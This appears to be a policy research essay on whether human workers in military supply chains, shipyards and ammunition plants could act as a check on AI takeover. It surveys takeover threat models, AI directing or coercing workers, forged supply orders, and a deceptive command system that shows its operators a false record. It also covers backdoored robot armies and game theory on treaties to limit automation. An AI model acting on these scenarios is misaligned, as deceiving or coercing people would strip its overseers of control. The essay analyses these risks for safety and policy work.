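# Automation of Military Logistics, Shipbuilding and Munitions Production

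## How armed forces are supplied, and what it means to remove the people

Military logistics is the work of getting ammunition, fuel, food and spare parts to the units that use them, and repairing what breaks. Armed forces also depend on the shipyards that build warships and the plants that make ammunition. All of this work has always taken many people. Governments are now paying to replace some of them with machines, such as trucks that follow one another without drivers, robots that weld hull plate, and shell production lines that need fewer operators.

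Some writers on AI risk think the people who remain could be a safeguard, because an AI system would struggle to seize or hold power while it depended on people for supplies and weapons. On that view, it might be worth having a human-operation rule, meaning a law, treaty or contract that requires people to carry out a given physical task. But if states automate military supply and arms production, would any human labor remain for such a rule to protect?

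A rule could only be effective at a human chokepoint, a step where a physical process stops if human workers are absent or refuse to work. Counting workers is not enough to identify these steps, so one has to examine the whole process.

### From a steel bar to a gun

The 155-millimeter shell is an artillery round that howitzers fire at targets several miles away. According to TIME's *Inside the U.S. Army Plant Making Artillery Shells for Ukraine*, roughly 300 people worked in early 2023 at the Scranton Army Ammunition Plant in Pennsylvania, which makes the shells' steel bodies. Trucks bring in steel rods 20 feet long. A magnet lifts the rods into the forge shop, where robotic saws cut them into foot-long billets, which are heated in furnaces at 2,000 degrees for an hour. Robotic arms then carry each billet through three stations that pierce, stretch and press it in about 90 seconds. The shells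 cool during a long ride on hanging claws. They are then inspected, put through a series of machines that shave off about 30 pounds of metal, and painted. The process takes about three days.

Machines do nearly all the heavy and hot work here. Workers keep the grinders, lathes and furnaces running around the clock and handle the steps between machines. For example, a photograph in *People and progress* (Wheaton, 2025) shows an employee preparing a shell for the automated weld that attaches a copper band to its body.

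Trucks take the finished shell bodies ten hours west to the Iowa Army Ammunition Plant for load, assemble and pack, the last stage of ammunition making, in which workers and machines fill the bodies with explosive, finish them and pack them. *Iowa Army Ammunition Plant employees moving 155mm projectile cases* (Whipple, 2026) shows workers bringing the empty bodies to the start of that process in June 2025. *Iowa Army Ammunition Plant 155 Production* (Eldridge, 2026) shows the crew of the melt-pour building, where molten explosive goes into the shell. The Army owns both plants and contractors run them (Wheaton, 2023, *Nine global media outlets take tours at two JMC subordinate installations*), so most of the people on these lines are company employees, not soldiers. TIME reports that the Iowa plant also fits the fuze, but Richard Hansen, who oversees Scranton for the Army, told reporters that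 the fuze is fitted in the field for security reasons (AFP, 2024, *In Scranton, aging US factory makes shells for Ukraine*). Fitting it there adds another manual task close to the gun.

From the factory or a depot, as Wilson (2025), in *Ammunition Supply Points*, describes the route, ammunition flows to large stores in the theater of war, then to supply points nearer the fighting, then to units. The U.S. Army's *Munitions Operations* (2023), the service's manual on the subject, names the people at each stop:

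- The main supply point sits near the port and receives everything that comes through it. Ammunition platoons run it, with handlers on forklifts, stock-control staff and inspectors. A certified inspector looks over all opened ammunition.
- At a combat brigade's transfer point, teams of one chief and four handlers shift loads from the trucks that come up from the rear to those that go forward.
- Drivers from a forward support company collect the loads, on steel platforms that their trucks can hoist aboard, and take them to the fighting units.
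- The gun crew lifts the shells from the ground to the weapon itself.

These steps run in series, so even a fully automated forge would supply nothing to a gun if nobody drove the forklift at the transfer point. The steps differ in how soon a stoppage would affect the guns. Shell bodies can wait months at Scranton before a truck takes them to Iowa, so a walkout there would leave the guns short only after the stocks ran down. A walkout by the handlers behind a brigade would leave them short within days, perhaps hours.

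### From steel plate to the sea

Warships take years to build and are built in small numbers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described the usual sequence in May 2024. The yard cuts steel plates and welds them into blocks, each forming all or part of a compartment. Early on, workers fit the blocks with pipes, ladders and brackets for machinery and cable. Welders then join the blocks into larger sections. The yard places the first large section in a drydock, a step now called laying the keel, and welds the other sections to it while overhead cranes lower in engines and propeller shafts. When the hull is watertight, the yard floods the dock and tows the ship to a quay for final outfitting and tests.

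Many specialized trades share this work. Popular Science's *In photos* shows a crane operator using a magnet to lay plate on the cutting bed for the transport ship USS Fort Lauderdale. A "burner" runs the plasma cutter, and Macey (2021), in *Fabrication Starts of U.S. Navy's New Arleigh Burke-Class Destroyer*, shows one making the ceremonial first cuts for a new destroyer. Shipfitters align and secure hull sections, bulkheads and decks, working from written instructions and digital drawings, according to *Shipfitters*, a recruiting page of HII, the largest American naval shipbuilder. For an aircraft carrier, the American Welding Society's *Fabricating the Enterprise's Newest Successor* lists machinists, electricians, sheet metal workers, pipefitters, riggers, painters, ventilation technicians and inspectors as well as welders.

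Shipyard work is less repetitive than forge work, which probably matters for automation. The forge at Scranton runs the same 90-second cycle hundreds of times a day. The first ship of a class usually serves as its own prototype, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Shipbuilding 101*, and its drawings keep changing while the yard builds it.

### Who drives, and who decides

"Unmanned" and "autonomous" cover several arrangements that leave very different amounts of human work behind.

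Under remote control, a person steers the machine from a distance throughout the task. The benefit is safety, because nobody is in the cab, but the truck still needs a driver and stops when the driver stops.

Under supervised autonomy, a machine carries out the task while a person, who may be on board, watches and can step in. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) recommended, as a first stage, putting a soldier in the driver's seat of every truck to monitor the software that drives it. The soldier is needed because if one truck in a self-driving column stops at an obstacle it cannot handle, the whole column becomes a target until someone takes the wheel.

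Then there is operation with no person involved, though this may refer to only one task, such as driving. Two companies that were developing the Army's self-driving trucks told Breaking Defense (2018) that they could take the soldiers out altogether and let a truck drive itself along a route that a soldier had chosen. People would still load and unload the truck.

A further distinction, which applies to all of these, is between decisions made by software and physical work done by machines. Much of military supply is paperwork and arithmetic. In the Army's manual, operations officers estimate how many rounds each weapon will need per day, logistics staff compare that with what is available, and an ammunition officer checks each request before the handlers issue anything. Software could take over all of those judgments, but the shells would still have to be moved. Supply can continue with difficulty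 without computers, but not without forklift drivers. The manual directs planners to prepare to work without their information systems, and transfer-point crews to keep accounts by hand when communications fail.

Ammunition plants also combine automation with human work. Wheaton reported in December 2025 that the Army was testing AI there to predict equipment failures and to help inspectors who read X-rays of munitions, and that even the fully automated line for 40-millimeter rounds in Iowa relied on human oversight. "We are always going to need an artisan workforce," said Brigadier General Dan Duncan, who commands the Army's ammunition plants and depots. His remark appeared in an Army article about the value of the workforce, and it is more useful as a description of the plants in 2025 than as a forecast.

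### A measure of dependence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed watching for the point at which AI systems have enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without human labor (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she suggests measuring how close any sector of the economy is to this milestone by asking how far its output would fall if all the people in it vanished.

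In every major sector, Cotra writes, the answer is and has always been 100 percent. Tractors and combine harvesters have transformed farming, and without people they would sit in the fields while everyone starved. She then names three points on the way down from 100:

- *Adequacy* is the first time machines alone produce anything at all in the sector, however badly.
- *Parity* comes when removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people.
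- *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would raise output. Chess is there already: a person teamed with a chess computer can at best defer to it on every move.

Let T be what people and machines produce together, M what the machines would produce alone and P what the people would produce alone. Removing the people reduces output by a share 1 − M/T, and removing the machines reduces it by 1 − P/T. Adequacy means M > 0, parity M > P, and supremacy M > T. The two losses need not add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra guesses that farming would lose well over 90 percent of its yield without the machines and all of it without the people. No sector can reach parity before adequacy, because as long as M is zero, the people matter at least as much as the machines, however capable the machines are.

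Output per worker, which is T divided by the number of workers, is a different quantity. It can rise for centuries while M stays at zero, as it did in farming. Labor saving here means a fall in the human hours needed for a given output, which may leave the process fully dependent on the people who remain. A new saw cell at Scranton raised capacity with fewer operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts*, but it still has operators. Similarly, RAND's convoy with a soldier in every cab put 28 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice, and the Georgetown Security Studies Review cites a 38 percent rise in soldier productivity from the same RAND work. The two figures measure nearly the same gain, since 72 soldiers doing the work of 100 are each doing about 39 percent more, and neither shows how a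 convoy would perform without soldiers.

Cotra's measure is hard to apply in practice for two reasons. The result depends on how long one waits, since an automated forge might run for an hour after the last worker left but stop as soon as a tool broke. Adequacy would also be hard to detect, because nobody would bother to hand the work over to machines that could only just manage it, as Cotra notes of AI research, and no army would send everyone home from a shell plant as a test.

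### Ten trucks, with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an army sends ten truckloads of ammunition forward each day in one convoy. Each truck has two drivers, so the convoy has twenty. The army then converts the convoy to leader-follower driving, in which driverless trucks follow a truck driven by a person. Two drivers remain in the first truck, nine trucks follow with empty cabs, and the same ten loads arrive.

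The convoy has cut its drivers by 90 percent, from 20 to two, and each driver now accounts for ten times as much cargo. Nothing would move without those two, so by Cotra's measure the convoy is exactly as dependent on people as before.

Besides the drivers, the crew in this example includes eight people to load and unload, two to fuel the trucks and six mechanics. After the change, the new sensors and computers require two more mechanics.

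| Invented example | Two drivers in every truck | One driven truck, nine followers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 20 | 2 |
| Loaders | 8 | 8 |
| Fuelers | 2 | 2 |
| Mechanics | 6 | 8 |
| All people | 36 | 20 |
| People per truck | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Truckloads per driver | 0.5 | 5 |
| Truckloads per person | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Truckloads with no people | 0 | 0 |

The row for people per truck gives the operator ratio, which is the number of people needed to run one machine, including those who load, launch, recover and repair it. Counting only drivers would put the new convoy's ratio at 0.2, a tenth of the true figure. Each group is also a separate chokepoint. Without loaders the convoy stops that day, without fuelers it stops when the tanks run dry, and without mechanics it shrinks over weeks as trucks break down.

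*The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes an Army truck company in Louisiana that trained with one crewed truck leading four uncrewed ones. The goal for the 2030s is nine uncrewed trucks behind each leader. The paper says that the Army's aim in developing the technology is not to shrink its truck companies. The soldiers it frees will crew escort vehicles, rest, and take over when a convoy comes back, so that the trucks can run around the clock. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Mathews, 2022) makes a calculation similar to the one above, in which twenty trucks need two soldiers instead of 40, but it counts only drivers and their assistants. *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (National Academies, 2002) found that the unmanned systems of its day needed many more repair technicians than crewed ones. The ratio may well have improved since then,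 but the finding is a reason not to assume that maintenance shrinks along with driving.

The conversion reduces the number of people it takes to stop the convoy. When every truck had its own crew, two drivers who refused to go would stop one load in ten. Now two drivers can stop all ten, provided that nobody else can take their seats. At first the army could call on any of the eighteen drivers it had displaced, but years later it might not find a replacement.

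The same concentration makes the two drivers easier to bribe, threaten or replace with loyalists. Cotra raises this risk in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Both think sustaining today's AI systems probably takes tens of millions of people. Cotra wants somebody to track that number, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for an AI takeover. Lee expects the number to stop falling well before that. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialized machines, hire a person for the rest, such as unloading a self-driving truck, and then expand the whole operation. If labor per unit falls by 99 percent while output grows a hundredfold, the number of workers stays the same.

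### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what would follow from a chokepoint, but finding out whether one exists takes evidence. Budgets record intentions, which can differ from results. According to GAO, the US Navy received $206 billion for shipbuilding between 2007 and 2018, more than the $182 billion it had planned on, but ended the period with 280 ships instead of the planned 330. Field trials show that a machine can do a task under conditions the testers chose, and RAND warned in 2020 that automated driving had mostly taken place on good roads with standard markings. Wartime use is a harder test, but armies and manufacturers choose which missions to publicize and seldom count the people supporting the machine. Contracts and audits show what a shipyard bought and sometimes whether it worked. Production records give output and occasionally head counts, which can be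 used to calculate labor savings but rarely to measure dependence. Chinese doctrine, exercises and state media show what the military wants and what it chose to stage, but much less about what its units routinely do.

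## Theory: human labor as a limit on AI takeover, and rules that would preserve it

AI systems still depend on human labor to keep running. According to a post by AI Impacts, a research group, an AI system that killed everyone on Earth would probably doom itself too. Its computers need electricity from power plants that people run and replacement parts that people make.

The argument that human labor limits a takeover builds on this dependence. Spelled out in steps, it goes:

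1. An AI system that seizes power and is to keep it needs physical things: electricity and chips to run on, and weapons, ammunition and fuel if anyone resists.
2. People make, move and repair those things, and at some steps no machine can take their place.
3. Those people can refuse to work, and nobody can replace them quickly.
4. So an AI system cannot hold power for long unless enough of them cooperate.
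5. Rules that keep people at those steps would therefore preserve a limit on takeover that automation would otherwise remove.

Step 1 mixes two kinds of need. An AI system needs power plants and chip factories to exist, but it needs shells and supply trucks only to fight. Keeping human workers in ammunition plants could hinder a takeover by armed force, but it would do little to stop one that worked through hacking, money or persuasion. It would also still allow power plants to be automated.

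In 2025 a RAND team asked what AI would need in order to kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, disease and climate change. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000. The team could not rule out a combination of engineered pathogens, or the secret manufacture of a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. For any of this to succeed, the AI would need four capabilities:

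- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough.
- It would have to carry on without human support, because there would be more to do after society began to collapse.

The RAND team concluded that an attempt to cause human extinction would fail without all four capabilities. That supports the dependence argument, but only for extinction, which is much harder to achieve than takeover. Rulers do not usually kill their subjects, because they need their work. An AI system that governed a living population could manage without the last capability on RAND's list, so the study shows only that an AI system that still needs people would undermine itself by killing them all.

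### How long AI will need people

Human labor limits AI takeover only as long as AI systems need it, and Cotra and Lee differ by decades on how long that will be. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might take only five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives a less than 10 percent chance that it happens within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never does.

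Much of the disagreement is about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is how the robots are controlled rather than their bodies, and she expects control to improve along with AI in general. The financial incentive should also help, because AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and anyone who could automate chip production would profit from it. She also leaves open the possibility that very capable AI could do without humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines modeled partly on living things.

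Lee has doubts about robots' bodies. The human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor could not replace a human worker. Even once a prototype matches a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair. His example is Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. They worked fine when he visited six years earlier, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't.

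Lee also thinks workers know a great deal that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra answers that firms will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI will become good enough at learning by trial and error to rediscover it.

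These are informed guesses, and both participants would change their minds on much the same evidence: how many humanoid robots firms build, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Starship's experience suggests that physical technology spreads slowly, but a lunch-delivery business has thin profit margins, and an army at war is not constrained by them. Neither date is an estimate of when an army could do without its drivers or shell makers. Driving a forklift is much simpler than running a chip plant, but an ammunition line with few operators still depends on people if it needs an outside repair crew.

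### Workers whom AI could pay, direct or deceive

An AI system could need people's labor without needing their consent. If it had money, it could hire workers as any employer does, and it might get far more work out of them than employers do now.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this to be an early stage of a much larger change, a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Before there are enough robots for that, AI would direct human workers, who would carry phones with cameras and microphones. Software would watch what they did, advise each of them in real time and coordinate whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could make individual workers about twice as productive and organizations about three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might also double the number of manual workers.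 Together, these changes could raise physical output roughly tenfold. Fully autonomous factories would come next, with the number of robots doubling perhaps once a year at first, followed by nanotechnology.

The authors call this a rough research note and are not confident of the numbers. The order of events is easier to defend, because directing people takes only cognitive ability and so could happen well before robots can do what people do. Despite his doubts about robots, Lee agrees that a society in which an AI model gives people orders through earpieces could in theory exist a decade or more before robots could replace people cost-effectively. He hopes people would not put up with it.

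Under that arrangement, people would still do the work, but they would be much easier to replace. An experienced machinist at a shell plant has leverage because training another one takes years. If an AI supplies the expertise through an earpiece, almost anyone physically able could do the job. Davidson and Hadshar similarly suggest that wages might become more equal as AI direction made workers more interchangeable. A plant could therefore keep all its workers and still lose most of the protection they were supposed to provide.

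The reply is that hired workers can quit, and that an operation with millions of workers is hard to hide and easy to disrupt. This seems right while the number stays in the millions, but the argument weakens as the number falls, as the number of drivers did in the hypothetical convoy.

Another objection is that AI systems could take over before robots can replace human workers. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks. They could also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret. Human regimes have used similar coercion, for example in German arms factories during the Second World War, which ran partly on forced labor.

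An AI system that took over while it still needed human workers would be vulnerable to strikes and sabotage until it had robots to replace them, which on Lee's timeline could take decades. People might be able to reverse the takeover during that time, though the AI's dependence on them seems less likely to prevent one. They would have to organize against whoever controlled the police and communications, and forced labor has often lasted until an outside army ended it.

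Step 3 of the argument also assumes that workers know what they would be refusing. The handlers at an ammunition transfer point see a request for a number of pallets and a truck to load them on. Software could come to write those requests, and a forged one would look like any other. Deceiving a supply sergeant should be easier than deceiving the nuclear operators imagined in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). In that scenario, a command system shows its operators a flawless record of authentications and confirmations from an ally, but its actual reasoning ignores the ally and leads it to recommend a first strike.

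People do sometimes catch such things. Fujimoto and Benz cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to notify his superiors, but he trusted his intuition and declared a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. But Petrov's job was to deal with warnings, and he had reason to distrust the system, whereas a forklift driver isn't asked to judge whether a war is real. If a human-operation rule kept people on the forklifts but left the orders to software, the drivers could refuse an order but wouldn't have the information to know when they should. To work, the rule would also have to cover the paperwork, so that someone could confirm independently of the software who had sent an order and why.

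### How much leverage partial dependence gives

An AI system may also depend on people only partly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this case as a bargain over one unit of resources, in which people get a share x and the AI gets the rest. If people get at least x̄, the share that sustains their labor, institutions and infrastructure, the AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. If they get less, it produces only a fraction θ of that amount. The fraction ranges from 0, if the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, if it does not need them.

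Suppose the AI places no value on human welfare. If it took everything and did without people, it would produce κθ. If it paid people a share x to keep working, it would produce κ(1 − x), so paying them is worthwhile only when x is less than 1 − θ. People, meanwhile, need some share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal that leaves both sides better off therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

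In an example with invented numbers, people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as before, and a tenth is enough to keep them working. A deal that leaves them as well off as before is then possible until the AI could produce 80 percent as much alone as it does with human help. This threshold does not depend on the AI's capability, κ, so in this model a more powerful AI that still needs people has just as much reason to share resources with them.

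The formula shows that a good deal exists, but not that people will get it. On the path Mohseni uses as an illustration, the deal becomes a bad one earlier because the AI's bargaining power keeps growing. Once θ reaches 1, people's only leverage is the damage they can do, and in the example they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's maximum output. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become more independent and harder to hurt as it becomes more capable. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI's dependence on them need not end.

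In the model, θ is the share of output that would continue if people stopped work, so it plays much the same part as the ratio M/T did earlier. A human-operation rule is an attempt to keep θ low by law, but it can easily fail to do so. For example, a law requiring an operator in every shell plant would be satisfied by someone who pressed a button in the morning and sat beside an automated line, even though θ would be nearly 1. To preserve any human leverage, the rule would have to forbid the machinery that makes the operator unnecessary, which would be a much greater sacrifice for an army.

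Mohseni concludes that exchange cannot replace alignment, meaning AI whose goals include human welfare, because a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honor today's terms once it no longer has to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk of one route to catastrophe, but other routes may remain open. Keeping human truck drivers would do nothing to obstruct another route they describe, in which people hand over more and more decisions, without any battle, until they have no realistic way to take them back.

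### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

Dependence on people also restrains human rulers, so this argument applies even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to function. AI could remove that need gradually, without a sudden takeover.

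Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government's reliance on soldiers and police ties it to the population in two ways. First, it cannot do too much harm to these forces or the people they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Second, soldiers can refuse particular orders, individually or collectively. They argue that automation would weaken both constraints, and compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to care what their citizens think.

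MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the same case about dictators, who today depend on a coalition of supporters who might desert them. An army of drones and robots built to obey would not desert. They write that such an army could be seized through political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders or cyberattack, and that a company at the technological frontier might even build one from scratch. Loyalty could also last longer than usual, because a regime could save a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with new copies of it.

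The argument about rulers avoids one weakness of the argument about AI takeover, since a coup is hard to conceal from the people who supply it, and they are much more likely to know whom they are serving. Supply workers may still have less leverage than soldiers, because putting down a protest takes very few artillery shells. The people who charge, repair and transport the machines would matter more than those who make ammunition.

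A human-operation rule would also bind a government only while courts, a legislature or a treaty partner could enforce it. A government planning to turn its army on its citizens would probably repeal the rule first, but the repeal would be a visible warning, and building and testing the replacement machines would take time. History gives reason for modest expectations, since states that relied entirely on human beings have carried out genocide, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. In their view, that reliance still left people some influence and made such systems collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic needs.

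### Two states deciding whether to automate

A government that accepts all this and wants to keep people in its supply lines still has to consider its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defense to fall behind states that hand more over to AI. A simple game shows when this competitive pressure is decisive.

Two states each choose whether to keep people in military supply and production or to automate. Four quantities matter, and the values here are invented:

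- A state that automates alone gains a military edge, g = 4.
- A state that keeps people while its rival automates loses d = 5 by falling behind.
- Automating costs a state c = 2 in breakdowns, hacking, lost jobs and a weaker check on its own rulers, after subtracting what it saves in wages.
- Each state suffers e = 3 when the other automates, because an AI takeover or accident that began in one army might not stop at the border.

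Each cell gives State A's payoff and then State B's, with zero for the world in which both keep people.

| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| A automates | 2, −8 | −5, −5 |

A does better by automating whether B keeps people (2 against 0) or automates (−5 against −8). The same is true for B, so both automate and each ends up with −5, when both could have had 0 by keeping people. In general, a state does better by automating, whatever its rival does, when c is smaller than both g and d. The shared danger, e, makes the outcome worse but doesn't affect either state's choice, so convincing both governments that automation endangers the whole world would not be enough to stop them.

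A higher c, the cost that a state bears itself, can change the result. If c rose above 5 in this example, neither state would automate, and no treaty would be necessary. If c were between 4 and 5, each state would keep people as long as it trusted the other to do so.

Several pressures push c up. Workers and their unions resist losing jobs. Reliability is also a concern. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems in critical infrastructure may freeze, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically in conditions unlike their training. Such conditions are common in war. For a general, the strongest deterrent may be hacking. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyberattack could disable an automated force, or might even give the attacker command of it.

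Progress in AI pushes the other way by raising g and d. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that physical output in a fully automated economy could double about every year. A two-year head start would then mean four times the production, including of shells and drones. The estimate assumes AI that can do any human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. If he is even roughly right about the growth that would follow, ordinary worries about jobs and breakdowns would not hold a government back for long.

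Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He uses this to argue that a few tasks that are hard to automate would not prevent explosive growth. It also implies that a state could reserve a few tasks for people and give up little output for some time. A human-operation rule limited to real chokepoints would therefore leave each state with much less to gain by cheating than a general ban on automation would.

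### What verification could change

Mutual limits on automation could lead each state to weigh the shared danger, if each had a decent chance of catching the other cheating. Suppose that both promise to keep human workers, that inspectors detect cheating with probability q, and that the honest state then automates in time to cancel the cheater's edge. In the example, a cheat that succeeds is worth 2 and one that fails is worth −5. Cheating has an expected value of 2(1 − q) − 5q, which is negative once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent. In general, the expected value is negative when q > (g − c)/(g + e). The shared danger, e, matters here because a cheater who is caught ends up in a world where both states have automated. Inspectors could miss some cheating and still deter it, provided they detected the rest early enough for the honest state to respond.

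Fujimoto and Benz explain why this is difficult for military AI. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used a neutron detector to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked identical on the outside. No comparable instrument can establish what an AI system will do. Fujimoto and Benz think the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, is a closer parallel. Governments and private firms do the relevant research, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of it has civilian uses.

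Rules requiring human operators might be somewhat easier to check than limits on software, since an inspector can see whether a truck has a driver. It is harder to establish that the truck needs one. In a leader-follower convoy, a software update could in principle remove the need for the last driver, the one in the lead truck. Inspectors would have to look for the sensors and actuators that would let that truck drive itself, and many of the same parts serve as safety equipment in crewed trucks.

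Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that each state should insist on its *adversary* keeping human control of its forces. They admit this is counterintuitive, but it follows from the game. A is better off if B keeps people, by 7 if A has automated and by 8 if it has not. States usually bargain hardest over what their rivals may deploy, so there may be more to negotiate about than first appears.

The two states would find it much easier to agree on limits while the human crews still existed. Once both have automated, neither can safely go back alone, because its payoff would fall from −5 to −8. They would have to reverse together, which would be harder by then. Drivers and machinists would have retired without training successors, and planners would rely on AI for work that no staff could take over at short notice. An army might be unable to reverse its automation without a dangerous period in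 which neither machines nor people could supply it.

The problem gets worse with more than two countries. Binder argues that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring one, and that if the United States gives them up and China does not, China will gain a much larger industrial base. Even a deal between the two, he argues, would leave every other country to be policed. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect that only a few countries would need to defect for the limits to fail. They think AI could offer a new way to help, for example by verifiably binding two automated militaries to a treaty. That would ease the competition between countries, but it would mean trusting AI to enforce limits that were meant to avoid the need to trust it.

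### Rules that already exist

Laws and contracts already require people in some kinds of transport and industrial work, though very few of them reach military supply.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Even where the Act applies, it would not preserve human labor. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that it permits fully automated operation of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, as long as people can oversee the system. A system that meets this requirement could still be capable of running without any people.

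The Safety of Life at Sea Convention requires governments to ensure that ships have sufficient and efficient crews, but the navigation chapter, which contains this requirement, exempts warships and naval auxiliaries, the tankers and supply ships that support a fleet. The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships covers cargo ships. It begins as voluntary guidance, and a binding version is to follow through the same convention. Neither the convention nor the code would prevent a navy from running its supply ships without crews.

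American truck licensing rules determine who may drive a truck but do not require trucks to have a human driver. Federal regulations direct the states to exempt service members who drive heavy vehicles for military purposes from the commercial license that civilian truckers need. This makes it easier for the Army to use soldiers as drivers but does not oblige it to. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers weapons, not trucks or factories. In ammunition plants, explosives-safety rules even favor automation, because they limit how many people may work near the explosive.

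The closest thing to a human-operation rule on a military supply route is probably a union contract. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, has an agreement with port employers that runs until September 2030 and bars fully automated equipment, meaning equipment that works with no human interaction. Some military cargo passes through these ports. The contract shows that organized workers can win such a rule and enforce it themselves, without inspectors. But it permits partial automation, expires, and covers only one part of the supply route. When the dockworkers went on strike in October 2024, their union announced that they would keep handling military cargo. That may be admirable in an ordinary labor dispute, but the workers' ability to stop supplies is a check on military power only if they are willing to use it.

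No one appears to have developed a proposal for a rule requiring human operators in arms production. The closest suggestion is in a reader's comment on Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI. The commenter proposes banning robots that can do physical work only people can do now, partly to protect jobs and partly so that computers still need people to maintain them, but concedes that rogue nations might build the robots anyway.

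Detailed plans for international agreements focus on AI development instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, outlines a verified deal between the United States and China in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One of its principles is that progress should be reversible, so if the deal broke down, each side could use kill switches to destroy computing power that the other had added since signing. Military supply has no such switch, but a treaty could make its automation similarly reversible by requiring trucks with cabs, shell production lines that people can still run by hand, and enough trained crews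 to run them.

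## Budgets and official accounts: from Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Limits like these matter only if states are taking people out of military supply and arms production. Budgets are one place to look for evidence, and the American program with the most suggestive name is Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems by August 2025. "Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them.

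Replicator bought drones and uncrewed boats, mostly for combat. It did not automate supply lines or factories, and despite its name, it involved no self-replicating machines. *Move Fast and Scale*, a 2026 history of the program written for Harvard's Belfer Center by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, traces the name partly to the devices in *Star Trek* that make objects on demand. Hicks and Sherman hoped to repeat the buying process, in which the Pentagon would pick one thing its commanders urgently needed, get it to them in large numbers within two years, and then do the same for something else.

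The best-known purchase was the Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives into its target and explodes. A second group of purchases in 2024 included two small aircraft, the C-100 and the Ghost-X, and software for communications and control. Much of the list is secret and could include a cargo carrier, but nothing on the public part was chosen to carry cargo.

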